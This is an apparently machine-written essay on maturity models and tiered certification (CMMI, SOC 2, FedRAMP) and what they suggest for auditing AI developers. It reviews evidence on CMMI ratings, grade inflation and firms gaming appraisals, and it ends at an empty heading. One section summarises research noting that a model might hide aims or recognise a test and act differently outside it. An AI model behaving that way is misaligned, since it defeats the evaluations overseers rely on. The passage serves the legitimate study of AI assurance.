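# Maturity models and tiered certification as templates for AI assurance

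## What maturity models and tiered certificates are

A maturity model is a set of levels, usually numbered 1 to 5, that describes how systematic an organisation's way of working is. Firms at the lowest level improvise, while those at the highest measure their work and keep improving it. Tiered certification is a similar scheme that issues certificates in grades, each with its own requirements or depth of checking. Customers and regulators use these levels and grades to judge things they cannot inspect themselves, such as whether a software contractor will deliver on time or whether a cloud provider protects its clients' data.

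Grading of this sort is much older than computing. The Chicago Board of Trade set up a system for grading wheat in 1848, and John Moody issued bond ratings in 1909 (Dranove and Jin, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, 2010). The software industry adopted grading in the late 1980s, and researchers now propose to grade audits of advanced AI developers in a similar way.

### Why buyers rely on someone else's summary

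*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses used cars to show what happens when a seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at x, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5x. Every car ought to be sold, but the buyer cannot see x. At an asking price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is at most p/2, and a car of that quality is worth 0.75p to the buyer. This is less than p at any price, so no car sells. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade that never takes place, as well as the losses of cheated buyers.

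Guarantees, brand names and licences, which Akerlof lists, all reduce the problem but have limits. Dranove and Jin note that buyers learn little from experience when purchases are rare or when nobody can tell whether the product caused the failure. Warranties tend to cover complete breakdown and are uncommon for professional services, where the customer may be unable to judge the work even afterwards. A certifier can bring expertise, pool the experience of many buyers and rate competing sellers on one scale. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, describe third-party certification as often the only instrument for making such markets more transparent. They also find that it works better when sellers request it than when buyers do, because buyers can also learn something from a seller's decision to go without a certificate.

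Advanced AI fits the pattern closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can see little of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems. A developer that spends less on precautions can make claims similar to those of a more careful one.

### CMMI, SOC 2 and FedRAMP

CMMI (Capability Maturity Model Integration) began with a request for a way to assess the US government's software contractors, when many projects ran very late and cost double the planned budget. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University started work in November 1986. *Capability Maturity Model for Software* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1991) set out the five-level model from which CMMI descends. An appraiser now rates an organisation on levels that, according to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance*, range from work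 that is often late and over budget to continuous improvement.

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a report in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on the controls (specific safeguards or procedures) of a service firm, such as a cloud provider. The report can cover any or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It doesn't give a grade, but it comes in two types, one more demanding than the other.

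FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) certifies cloud services for US federal agencies so that agencies can draw on the same body of evidence. Each agency still decides whether a service suits its purpose. Many people inside and outside government mistook a "FedRAMP authorization" for a blanket acceptance of risk. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives this misunderstanding as one reason for renaming the authorization a certification.

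### Three kinds of ladder

Schemes that all speak of "levels" may be grading quite different things.

| Ladder | What rises with the level | Example | What a high level leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational maturity | How systematic the organisation's work is | CMMI maturity levels | Whether a particular product is any good |
| Requirements set by harm | The damage a failure would do, and with it the safeguards the rules demand | Low, moderate and high impact in US federal systems | Whether the safeguards work |
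| Assurance | The confidence a check gives in its conclusion | The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues | How good the thing checked is |

On the harm-based ladder, a federal agency considers how much harm would result if an information system lost its confidentiality, its integrity or its availability, and rates each loss low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's overall rating, as FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains. A system that holds nothing secret but whose outage would be a disaster therefore counts as high-impact. The rating describes the potential harm, so it would be the same whether the safeguards were excellent or missing.

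An assurance level describes how rigorous an audit is. An auditor who accepts the company's documents and interviews a manager can support only a weaker conclusion than one who inspects the systems and looks for deception. The level doesn't depend on the findings, so a deep audit that concludes the company is doing badly still has a high assurance level. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors at higher levels rely less on the company's word.

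FedRAMP has recently moved towards a different kind of tier. Its certificates used to be labelled low, moderate or high, after the agencies' impact ratings. Since the 2026 rules, they have carried a class, from A to D, that shows how much assurance information the provider has committed to supplying. FedRAMP warns that the class does not show how secure a service is, and adds that many providers with world-class security programmes invest only in Class A or B to keep their government prices near their commercial ones. A hurried procurement officer could still mistake the class for a security score, because the same guidance lets agencies use the classes to "quickly gauge" a provider's general investment in security and loosely matches each class to impact levels. Class C, for example, is adequate for most low or moderate systems and some high ones.

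### Process, product and outcome

Schemes also differ in what the assessor looks at. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for the field's vocabulary, allows almost anything to be assessed, including a product, process, design, claim, person or organisation. The most important distinction when judging a grade is whether the evidence concerns how people work, what they make or what happens once others use it.

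Hospitals illustrate the trade-off. The share of a hospital's staff that is board certified is easy to establish but is a noisy indicator of how patients fare. Death rates are much closer to what patients care about, but they are hard to interpret. Deaths are rare enough that when the US Medicare programme compared hospitals, it could identify only 3 percent as clearly better or worse than the rest, according to Dranove and Jin. A large teaching hospital may also look bad because it admits sicker patients. Statistical adjustment helps, but different adjustments of the same data produce markedly different rankings.

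Checking process is appealing partly because the evidence exists before anything has gone wrong and the organisation controls it. But a process check is informative about results only if the two are linked. Paulk and colleagues openly state that their model rests on the assumption "that maturity is an indicator of capability". They define process capability as the range of results one can expect from following a process, and process performance as the results a project actually gets. They accept that the two can differ, for instance when a project adopts a radically new technology and its staff have to learn as they go. Data are needed to test whether maturity indicates capability in general.

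Product tests avoid some of this, since the assessor examines the product being sold. But with AI, they can miss harm from models that a company uses only internally, and risks that depend on the company's hardware, surrounding software and management. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole organisations, and they call it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole from one component tested in isolation.

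### Who checks, and what the result is called

A firm that checks itself carries out a first-party assessment, even if it hires an outside consultant to do the work on its behalf and under its control. A customer who checks a supplier carries out a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also counts regulators acting to protect consumers as second parties, because they represent the people who use the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. Under this definition the provider can still pay the third party, and in many schemes it does.

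In the international vocabulary, an attestation is any statement, issued after a check and a decision, that an object has met the stated requirements. It is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. Familiar standards behind such certificates include ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, according to *What is certification?* (2021), a page from IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies. In accreditation, an accreditation body examines the certifier itself and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent.

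Accountants use "attestation" more narrowly, for an independent accountant's signed opinion on a claim made by a company's management. A SOC 2 report is an attestation in this sense. It "is not a certification", insists Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. Her reasons are that the report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and that engagements can differ in what they cover, so an identical badge on every company's website is misleading. FedRAMP nevertheless refers to firms that hold "a SOC 2 Type II certification". It is more useful for a buyer to ask who checked what, and against which requirements, than to rely on either term.

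### What an AI model can do and what it tends to do

Most of these ideas carry over to familiar questions about AI, such as whether a developer protects its models from theft. Alignment properties, which are claims about what an AI system tends to do or aims at, are less familiar. Examples are that a model refuses dangerous requests, that it accepts being shut down, and that it has no hidden aims, meaning goals it pursues but conceals from its developers and users.

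All three differ in kind from a claim about ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a propensity as what a system tends to do. A model may be able to write working malware and still refuse nearly everyone who asks for it. The older maturity literature can mislead here, because Paulk and colleagues use "capability" to mean the results one can expect, which is closer to what AI researchers call a propensity.

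Capability and propensity need separate measurements. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity. Many models avoided risky behaviour only when the signs of harm were explicit. The mathematics also differs. In the usual model of a capability test, the chance of success rises as ability exceeds difficulty, so more ability is always better. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends that model to tendencies, where too much can hurt performance as badly as too little. For example, a task may require some caution but go badly if the system is too timid. In the later battery, each test item therefore has a lower and an upper bound, and researchers place a system on a scale from −3 to +3 based on its performance across many such intervals. The first trials covered four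 tendencies, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems of similar ability, differences on these scales led to predictable differences in performance.

A hidden aim is harder to assess than any of the four. An assessor can look at behaviour or at the model's internals, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) observes that most current safety assessments take the form of questionnaires, which its title rejects as a measure of agents' safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that bad behaviour in a test demonstrates misalignment, but good behaviour is not robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated system might recognise the test and act differently outside it.

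### Two questions to ask of any grade

Does the grade track the property that its users care about? And does it still do so once money depends on it?

Websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, according to a 2006 study by Benjamin Edelman that Dranove and Jin summarise. Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe issuing seals without much verification. Restaurant grades worked far better. After Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospitalisations for food-borne disease fell by 20 percent, largely because restaurants, and people cooking at home, improved their hygiene.

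The second question is harder, because pressure changes the behaviour of everyone involved. Car emissions inspectors may pass a failing car if a reputation for leniency brings in customers, and some motor vehicle departments have responded by testing the inspectors anonymously. Sellers adapt too. When the US government began publishing selected quality measures for nursing homes, the published measures barely improved while the unpublished ones got worse. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. The rates were imperfectly adjusted for how ill patients were, which gave hospitals a reason to turn away the sickest, and Dranove and Jin report that providers did begin to select their patients.

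## How a CMMI level is earned and what it predicts

In the 1980s the US Air Force was outsourcing more and more of its software work and had trouble choosing contractors. The Software Engineering Institute, which was responsible for improving the vetting, hired Watts Humphrey, IBM's former head of software development, in 1986. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), a feature in the magazine CIO, gives Humphrey's account of what followed. The Air Force wanted help finding competent people, but Humphrey saw that all its projects were in trouble no matter who did the work, so he decided to focus more on how suppliers worked and less on their proposals.

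The first version, in 1987, was a questionnaire about good software practices. Paulk and colleagues write that the institute meant it as a simple tool for finding weak spots, but too many people mistook it for the model itself. Bidders learned how to answer it. "It was easy to cram for the test," Jesse Martak, who had headed a development group at the defence contractor Westinghouse, told Koch. The Capability Maturity Model (CMM) of 1991 described the practices in detail. The institute also began to authorise lead appraisers, who went into firms to check that people did what their firm said they did.

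Related models for systems engineering, acquisition and staff management grew up around the CMM. By 2002 CMMI was superseding much of their content, according to *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002). CMMI has since spread well beyond software. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) presents it as best practices for any organisation, with optional parts on subjects such as security and, since July 2026, AI. CMMI lists the things a firm should be able to do, and the firm decides how to do them.

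### The five levels and the staged rule

The maturity levels start from a contrast between immature and mature firms. In the immature firm Paulk and colleagues describe, people improvise, managers spend their time on the latest crisis, and reviews and tests are cut first when a project runs late. Such a firm can still produce excellent software through the heroic efforts of a dedicated team, but it can repeat the success only if the same people are available for the next project. A mature firm bases its schedules on records of earlier projects, and its written process matches how people work.

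Each level between these extremes has its own practice areas, which the CMM called key process areas. A practice area is a topic the firm has to handle well, such as planning or peer review. It isn't itself a process, and Microsoft's *Background to CMMI* notes that one process may cross several areas. The mature version of the CMM had 18 areas containing 52 goals.

| Level | Name in the CMM | Focus | Areas at this level | Name in CMMI today |
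|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Competent people and heroics | None | Initial |
| 2 | Repeatable | Project management | Six, including planning and requirements management | Managed |
| 3 | Defined | Shared engineering processes | Seven, including training and peer review | Defined |
| 4 | Managed | Measured quality | Two, on statistics for process and product | Quantitatively Managed |
| 5 | Optimizing | Continuous improvement | Three, including defect prevention | Optimizing |

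"Managed" meant Level 4 in the CMM but means Level 2 in CMMI. CMMI Institute has also added a Level 0 for organisations whose work may not get finished.

In the CMM, appraisers marked each area as fully satisfied or not satisfied. A firm reached a level only if it satisfied every area at that level and the levels below, so a firm that missed any area at Level 2 stayed at Level 1.

A firm that satisfies all six areas at Level 2, both areas at Level 4, and every area at Level 3 except peer review is rated Level 2. The missing area means it fails Level 3, so its Level 4 work doesn't count. It satisfies 14 of the 15 areas up to Level 4 but gets the same rating as a firm that satisfies only the six at Level 2. A firm could even satisfy 17 of the model's 18 areas and be rated Level 1 because it neglected requirements management, a Level 2 area.

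The rule exists because each level lays a foundation for the next. Statistics on a project's progress, for example, are of little use if nobody planned the project properly. For a buyer, though, the single number leaves out a lot of information. CMMI Institute has kept the staged principle for maturity levels, but it also defines capability levels, from 0 to 3, for individual practice areas. A buyer who cares mostly about one area would learn more from those.

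Jung and Goldenson tested whether firms' practices group into these levels, using 676 assessments reported to the Software Engineering Institute between January 2000 and April 2002. They found three clusters of areas where the model has four: one for Level 2, one for Level 3, and one for Levels 4 and 5 together. Within each cluster, firms that satisfied one area tended to satisfy the others. Jung and Goldenson measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which equals Nr/(1 + (N − 1)r) for N areas with an average correlation of r. All three clusters scored above 0.9, the minimum they recommend when important decisions depend on a rating. With five areas, a score of 0.9 requires an average correlation of about 0.65.

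This evidence supports the lower levels better than the upper ones, because only 78 of the assessments covered the Level 5 areas, and 52 of those organisations had satisfied every one. A high alpha also doesn't show that the ratings are right, since ratings for different areas can rise and fall together without giving a buyer any information about the software.

### What happens in an appraisal

A firm that wants a formal rating first decides which part of the company and which parts of the model the appraisers will cover. The part of the company, called an organisational unit, is often small. In CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026), 72 percent of appraisals covered units of 50 people or fewer. The level applies only to that unit, and a customer of a large supplier may be dealing with a different unit.

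In the CMM years, appraisers looked at a "representative" 10 to 30 percent of a company's projects, according to Koch, and the median assessment in Jung and Goldenson's data covered four projects. Today a computer system draws the sample at random. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy* (2025) allows the lead appraiser to reject the first two samples, but the appraiser can avoid the third only by starting a new appraisal. If half of all possible samples contained a weak project and the draws were independent, an appraiser who rejected such samples whenever allowed would cut the chance of ending up with one from 1 in 2 to 1 in 8. The system draws the sample 35 to 60 days before the main phase of the appraisal, so the company has at least five weeks to prepare the chosen projects' documents.

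The appraisal team has at least four members, including a certified lead appraiser, according to CMMI Institute's *Types of CMMI Appraisals*. It collects evidence, such as plans and review records, from each sampled project and from functions that support several projects. For every practice in scope, the team records how well each project carries it out, along with any strengths and weaknesses.

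Appraisers use interviews to test whether the documents reflect real work. In the CMM method that Jung and Goldenson describe, the team interviewed project leaders, then middle managers, then groups of specialists. It combined its notes after each round and presented draft findings to the firm before settling the ratings. The interviews were confidential, but people weren't always candid. David Constant, a lead appraiser, told Koch about a company whose managers had coached all the developers on what to say. Constant stopped the interviews and began naming each interviewee only moments beforehand. He found the coaching sad because he thought the company was good enough to have earned its level without it.

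The team then rates each area based on its practices and sets the level based on the areas. The lead appraiser sends the results to the CMMI Institute for a quality review. The institute's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* says that many lead appraisers submit ratings without the findings behind them, and that some refuse to summarise their evidence when the institute asks.

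A rating from a full appraisal lasts three years. A lighter review, by a team of two or more, can extend it by two years. A firm may have up to three of these reviews in a row, so it could go about nine years between full appraisals. A firm that narrowly misses its target can try again within four months.

Evidence from a single pilot suggests that different CMMI appraisal teams agree well. Two teams independently appraised the same organisation against Level 5 and disagreed on only 5 of 79 goals. Jung and Goldenson, who report the pilot, attribute all five disagreements to difficulty in interpreting new parts of the model.

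### Results inside a single firm

The best-known figures on whether higher levels bring better results come from Motorola's Government Electronics Division. In *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, Diaz and Sligo (1997) sorted 34 of the division's projects by level and counted the defects that were not caught in the stage of work that introduced them. To compare programs in different languages, they converted each program's length into equivalent lines of assembly code.

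| Level | Defects per million assembly-equivalent lines | Productivity (Level 2 = 1) | Speed compared with an earlier project | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not available | Not available | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 890 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 411 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 205 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 126 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 9 |

Defects roughly halve with each level up to Level 4 and fall by a factor of seven from Level 2 to Level 5. A typical project of 100,000 source lines would spend an estimated $611,200 less on rework at Level 5 than at Level 2, a return of 677 percent on $90,180 of spending on process improvement. The estimate assumes that every defect takes 16 hours of work at $100 an hour. The savings were projected from the table and had not been measured on a real project.

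The table is less reliable than it looks. Each project assessed its own level every quarter by scoring its activities from 1 to 10, and it needed an average of at least 7 in every relevant area to qualify for a level. Outside assessors had rated the division at Level 4. They had accepted its policies as Level 5 but had not checked whether projects followed them, so the Level 5 row depends on the projects' self-assessments. Many of the projects were also unfinished, and their defect counts had to be adjusted for the share of the work done.

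Diaz and Sligo warn that the improvements were not entirely due to the rising levels. Motorola was also running separate company-wide drives for quality and for speed, and automatic code generation and the reuse of old code also affect productivity. Projects became slower and less productive at Level 3, which Diaz and Sligo attribute to the step from Level 2 bringing in too many new procedures at once. They conclude that Level 3 is the least beneficial level to aim for. Koch reports that by 2004 many US government agencies required at least Level 3 from bidders.

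*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) is a more careful analysis, covering 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity took extra effort, but it was also associated with better quality, which saved effort and time. The savings were larger than the extra effort, so more mature development took less time and effort overall. This makes the Motorola pattern more believable because it fits a plausible mechanism, in which people who make fewer mistakes spend less time correcting them.

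A defect count gives a misspelt menu and a crashed system equal weight. Hewlett-Packard once set out to cut both its overall defect density and its serious errors by a factor of ten. After nine years, defect density had fallen by a factor of 6 but critical and serious errors by a factor of only 2.5, which suggests that the easier problems were fixed first. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, describes this case and then examines the severity of 7,545 defects from one inventory system of 7.7 million lines. Its developer worked on the system for twenty years and rose from Level 1 to Level 5 in that time.

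The likelihood that a defect, once found, was severe fell significantly as the firm's process improved. The benefit was greater for large or complex software. It was smaller where the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete, which makes sense, since a disciplined team working from unclear requirements can still build the wrong thing.

Following one system at one firm removes many differences that would confound a comparison between companies, and the study also controlled for each project's size, complexity and ambiguity. But the level rose over time, and during the same two decades programming tools may have improved and the staff may have come to know the system better. The effects of such changes are hard to separate from the effect of the level.

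### Comparisons between firms

These studies test whether a firm does better work as it climbs the levels, but a buyer wants to know whether a Level 5 supplier will do better work than some other company at Level 3, with different staff and a different history. If strong firms often don't bother with appraisals while weak firms seek them to win contracts, the level would be a poor guide to choosing among firms even if every appraised firm improved.

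Evidence of the second kind is scarce. Koch describes the results when Reasoning, a company that inspects code automatically, examined 89 applications. On average, software from companies that claimed a CMM level had as many defects as software from companies that didn't. Level 5 companies had the highest defect rates. But when Reasoning sent the code back for repair and tested it again, only the code from the CMM companies had improved.

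The companies declared their own levels, and false claims were common enough at the time to make any comparison less reliable. Automatic inspection finds certain kinds of coding error but can't show whether a program does what the customer wanted. The applications may also have differed in difficulty. Still, the result casts doubt on using a level as a measure of product quality. The second test offers the model some support, because a company with a working process should be better at fixing a problem once somebody points it out.

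In *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, Agrawal and Chari also studied several firms, but only ones at Level 5, the highest level. They tested which factors predicted effort, duration and defects in 37 projects from four of these firms. Earlier research had pointed to many factors, such as staff skill and deadline pressure, but in this group only the size of the software predicted these outcomes. Models built on the data came within about 12 percent of the actual effort and duration on average, and within about 49 percent of the number of defects.

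The study concludes that one of the biggest rewards of high maturity is predictability. That would be valuable to a customer, perhaps more so than a lower average cost. But the study includes no projects from lower levels, so it can't show that Level 5 firms are more predictable than others. The four firms were a convenience sample from 141 Level 5 organisations worldwide, and nearly all the projects were business applications. With only 37 projects, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of staff skill. The models also use the number of lines of code the team wrote, which nobody knows when signing a contract.

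All of these studies concern the old CMM, and for today's CMMI the published evidence is mostly of another type.

### Goals that firms set for themselves

The Software Engineering Institute collected results from CMMI users in the mid-2000s. *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement* (Gibson, Goldenson and Kost, 2006) reports median improvements of 34 percent in cost, 50 percent in schedule and 48 percent in quality, with a return of four dollars for every dollar invested. The figures come from 35 organisations that chose their own measures and credited CMMI with their gains. An organisation that saw no gains from CMMI would have had little to contribute. The paper fairly describes the results as "ample proof of concept" about the model's potential, since they show that large gains are possible but not how common they are.

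CMMI Institute's 2026 report covers 24,246 appraisals from 2020 to 2025. The appraised units reported 83,379 objectives, or between three and four per appraisal, and had achieved 88 percent of them. The report's headline figure of 92 percent also includes the 4 percent described as "soon to be achieved". On average, defect density fell by 22 percent and on-time delivery rose by 9 percent.

Units must now report their results to get a rating, so they can't stay silent about a disappointing year, as they could in the 2006 collection. Each unit enters "before and after" figures on a standard form, and the appraisal team checks them, which gives some protection against invented numbers. The dataset is also large enough that a few star performers are unlikely to account for the result, and the institute left out the top tenth of improvements when it calculated the averages.

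But the units choose their own goals. A unit that plans to cut its defects by 5 percent and succeeds counts as much as one that plans to halve them and succeeds, so a manager who knows that an appraiser will look at the results has a reason to set a modest goal. Units may also choose to improve whatever went badly last year, and results tend to improve after a bad year without any help. The averages show that many of the gains were more than token, but not how many would have happened anyway.

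To know whether CMMI helped firms meet 92 percent of the goals they set themselves, somebody would have to follow similar firms that didn't use it. If those firms also met nine-tenths of their goals, the 92 percent would be little evidence that the model helped. The figure also doesn't help a buyer choose between levels, because it pools all of them. The institute nonetheless concludes that adopting CMMI "consistently yields significant improvements". The data support only the narrower claim that units which go through appraisal usually report meeting the goals they chose and usually convince an appraisal team that they did.

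The missing comparison also limits the older studies. Firms decide whether to pursue a level, and those that do may have more money or more committed managers than those that don't. Jung and Goldenson acknowledge this problem in their data, which came from organisations that volunteered for assessment or whose sponsors required it. They say their findings can't be generalised to other firms and have no causal implications. A convincing test would assign comparable projects to independently appraised firms at several levels and to firms with no level, and have the customers record the outcomes.

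### Process or competence

James Bach, a software testing specialist then working at the software company Borland, had asked for a controlled comparison much earlier. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) argues that the model "reveres process, but ignores people". He contends that software succeeds because skilled people solve ambiguous problems together, and that a written process can't replace their judgement. He compares software to chess, which a computer can play well by following a step-by-step procedure, though nobody has written a procedure that would make an ordinary person play consistently well.

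Bach's main evidence is that Microsoft, Borland and other innovative firms would have ranked at Level 1, the same level as any failed start-up, because they rarely managed their requirements formally enough for Level 2. Bach also objects to the order of the levels. The CMM placed defect prevention at Level 5, but Borland already held reviews after each project to learn from its mistakes, which looks very much like defect prevention.

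According to Bach, the Software Engineering Institute replied that innovation lay outside the model's scope and that a stable process gives people more freedom to innovate. It regarded heroism as an unsustainable sacrifice by a few gifted individuals. Paulk and colleagues had already argued that a company dependent on particular people has no basis for improving over the long term. This is a serious concern for a government buying a system it will have to maintain for twenty years. Bach concedes that the model may suit its original purpose, evaluating government contractors, and objects mainly to its use as a general theory of good software development.

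Bach's list of successful Level 1 companies shows that a firm can do well without a high level. But he picked the successes and didn't count the Level 1 firms that failed, so the list doesn't prove that the level is useless as a signal. Later studies haven't settled the dispute. Agrawal and Chari found that supervisors' ratings of their staff did not predict results at Level 5, which is what the defenders would expect if a good process evens out differences between people. But the sample is small, and all four firms in it may have hired well.

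Some buyers have met the problem Bach describes. Rick Harris, who directed application development at OnStar, a General Motors subsidiary, dealt with a manager from a Level 5 supplier who didn't know how to write a software test plan. "My people had to train him to do it," Harris told Koch. A rating based on a sample of projects can't guarantee the competence of each person a supplier later assigns to a customer.

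Bach's other lasting complaint is "level envy", in which a firm stops trying to improve its work and tries to raise its level instead. The two sides mostly agree on this. The Software Engineering Institute recognised the problem in the 1990s and took some steps against it, and CMMI Institute now says that organisations benefit from reaching a level only when they focus on business results. That is sound advice for a firm that wants to work better, but a firm that needs Level 3 to bid for a contract benefits from reaching it even if its work doesn't improve.

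## Why grades drift upward: the record of CMMI ratings

By January 1992 the Software Engineering Institute had results from 59 American software sites, most of which worked for the Defense Department. Most sites were at Level 1, a few had reached Levels 2 and 3, and none was at Level 4 or 5, according to Watts Humphrey's 1992 report for the institute. When the first profile of maturity levels came out that year, only the IBM group that wrote the space shuttle's onboard software had reached Level 5 in any kind of evaluation.

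The number of organisations at high levels then grew quickly. *The 2001 High Maturity Survey* (Paulk, Goldenson and colleagues, 2001) reports 25 organisations at Levels 4 and 5 in 1998, 61 in 1999 and 132 in March 2001. Those counts are for the old CMM, while the figures for CMMI are shares. They come from the Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005), Wilson's *Publicly Reported Data Begging for Analysis* (2009), KPMG (2018) and CMMI Institute.

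| Date | Level 3 | Level 5 | Levels 4 and 5 together | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | 29.7% | 19.2% | 23.2% | Latest appraisal of 782 organisations |
| November 2009 | Over 60% | Under 5.6% | 7.2% | Valid ratings on the public register |
| End of 2017 | Not available | Not available | About 10% | Appraisals |
| 2025 | 75% | 24% | 24 to 25% | Appraisals that year |

The rows count slightly different things, so small differences between them mean little, but the large changes are clear. The top levels' share fell between 2005 and 2009, then fully recovered. Level 2 accounted for 34.1 percent of organisations in 2005 but has almost disappeared. In 2025, Levels 1, 2 and 4 together made up 1 percent of appraisals.

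A buyer therefore learns less from a CMMI rating than before. Two rated organisations picked at random had about a 30 percent chance of holding the same level in 2005, and about a 62 percent chance in 2025.

### Four explanations

Ratings probably rose partly because firms improved. Carnegie Mellon University (2005) compared the first and latest results of 86 organisations appraised more than once. The share at Level 5 rose from 7.0 to 36.0 percent, while the share at Level 1 fell from 19.8 to 1.2 percent. But ratings never expired at the time, so a firm that had got worse had little reason to pay for another appraisal.

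Firms also choose which level to be appraised for. CMMI Institute describes Levels 3 and 5 as the most widely "chosen". The rarity of Level 4 ratings supports this reading, since a firm has to meet the Level 4 requirements to reach Level 5, yet almost no firms ask to be rated at Level 4.

Companies also choose which part of the business is appraised, and the appraised units have become much smaller. In 2005, 40.5 percent had 100 staff or fewer. *CMMI Status and Future* (Young 2012) puts the share at 68.2 percent by 2012, and it is nearly 90 percent in the data for 2020 to 2025. This should have pulled grades down, because small units used to have low ones. In 2005 only 2.6 percent of units with 25 staff or fewer were at Level 5, against 52.8 percent of those with between 1,001 and 2,000. If units of each size had kept their 2005 grades, today's mix of sizes would put about 7 percent at Level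 5, less than a third of the actual share. Small units may differ now from those in 2005, however. A unit of forty people could be a whole company, or a group that a large company picked because it was ready. The published figures give the size of the unit but not of the company around it.

A third possibility is that failures never reach the record. About 50 of the 5,120 appraisals in 2025 ended at Levels 1, 2 or 4. A firm that aims for Level 3 and falls short is rated Level 1 or 2, so even if all 50 were failed attempts at Level 3, the failure rate at that level would be little more than 1 percent. Either nearly every candidate is ready, or the unready ones drop out early and are missing from CMMI Institute's totals, which include only approved appraisals.

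There is some evidence that firms dropped out early. The appraisal method (called SCAMPI at the time) included a readiness review, meant to check that the appraisal could run efficiently. Carnegie Mellon's *The Best Intentions of SCAMPI V1.1* (2005), a presentation on how appraisers were using the method, criticizes the way this review had sometimes turned into a "pre-appraisal" that predicted the rating. A firm that gets a bad prediction can postpone the appraisal, and no failure is recorded. Firms were also selective about what they published. Listing in the public register was optional, and Wilson finds that 29 percent of the ratings listed in July 2005 were at Level 5, while the Software Engineering Institute's fuller data put the share at 19.2 percent.

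Finally, appraisers may have become more lenient, or been lenient from the start. Paulk and colleagues write in the 2001 survey that most organisations at Levels 4 and 5 first reached those levels under "a relaxed interpretation" of what Level 4 required. Sixty such organisations answered the survey. In a few cases the respondent did not know what an inspection or a walkthrough was, although both are common forms of peer review, which the model already required at Level 3.

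Only some of this rise is grade inflation, meaning higher grades without a matching rise in quality. The published counts can't separate the explanations, but other data could. A log of every appraisal firms begin, with its target level and outcome, would show how firms choose their targets and how many failures are missing from the counts. Researchers could measure leniency by sending in a second team that doesn't know the first team's result, or by mixing evidence files from 2005 with current ones and asking today's appraisers to rate both blind. If customers find that Level 5 suppliers deliver as well as they did twenty years ago, even though far more suppliers now reach that level, the improvement is real. Existing studies of whether levels predict quality don't follow suppliers in this way.

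China accounted for 62 of the 868 appraisals reported by mid-2005, or 7 percent, but for 79.4 percent of appraised units in CMMI Institute's latest report. Most of the firms in the last row of the table were not in the first, so the change in the averages is weak evidence of whether any particular firm improved.

### When a level becomes a condition of bidding

Humphrey argued in a 1992 report that customers had to reward maturity, because suppliers will not keep investing in something their customers don't value. He also thought faking was impractical, because a well-run project leaves a trail of change reviews, approvals and meeting minutes that people who have never done such work can't imitate. His main worry was that managers might expand the use of the evaluation method too quickly, before there were enough trained evaluators. Government teams had used it in more than 45 purchases by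 1992, three-quarters of them since the start of 1991.

Buyers did use CMMI ratings, mostly as a cut-off. If a contract requires Level 3, a supplier just below that level gains the right to bid by reaching it, but gains nothing by improving further within it. Suppliers should therefore cluster at the levels buyers ask for. Many government agencies asked for Level 3. Private companies choosing between unfamiliar offshore suppliers often looked for Level 5, which Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of Guardian Life Insurance, described to Koch as "a condition of getting into the game". Hardly anyone asks for Level 4, which fits the two peaks in the 2025 figures.

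Reaching a high level honestly was slow and expensive. Koch reports that moving from Level 1 to Level 5 took seven years on average, and that building the process cost many times the roughly $100,000 spent on the assessment. A supplier that needed a high rating sooner to win a contract had faster ways to get one.

A supplier could narrow the scope of its appraisal to a unit that was already in good shape. In *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (2004), Presson points out that the scope is negotiable and that buyers should understand how the definition of the "organization" affects the result. The supplier could also change assessors, or coach its staff before the interviews, as David Constant found one company doing.

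### The arithmetic of trying again

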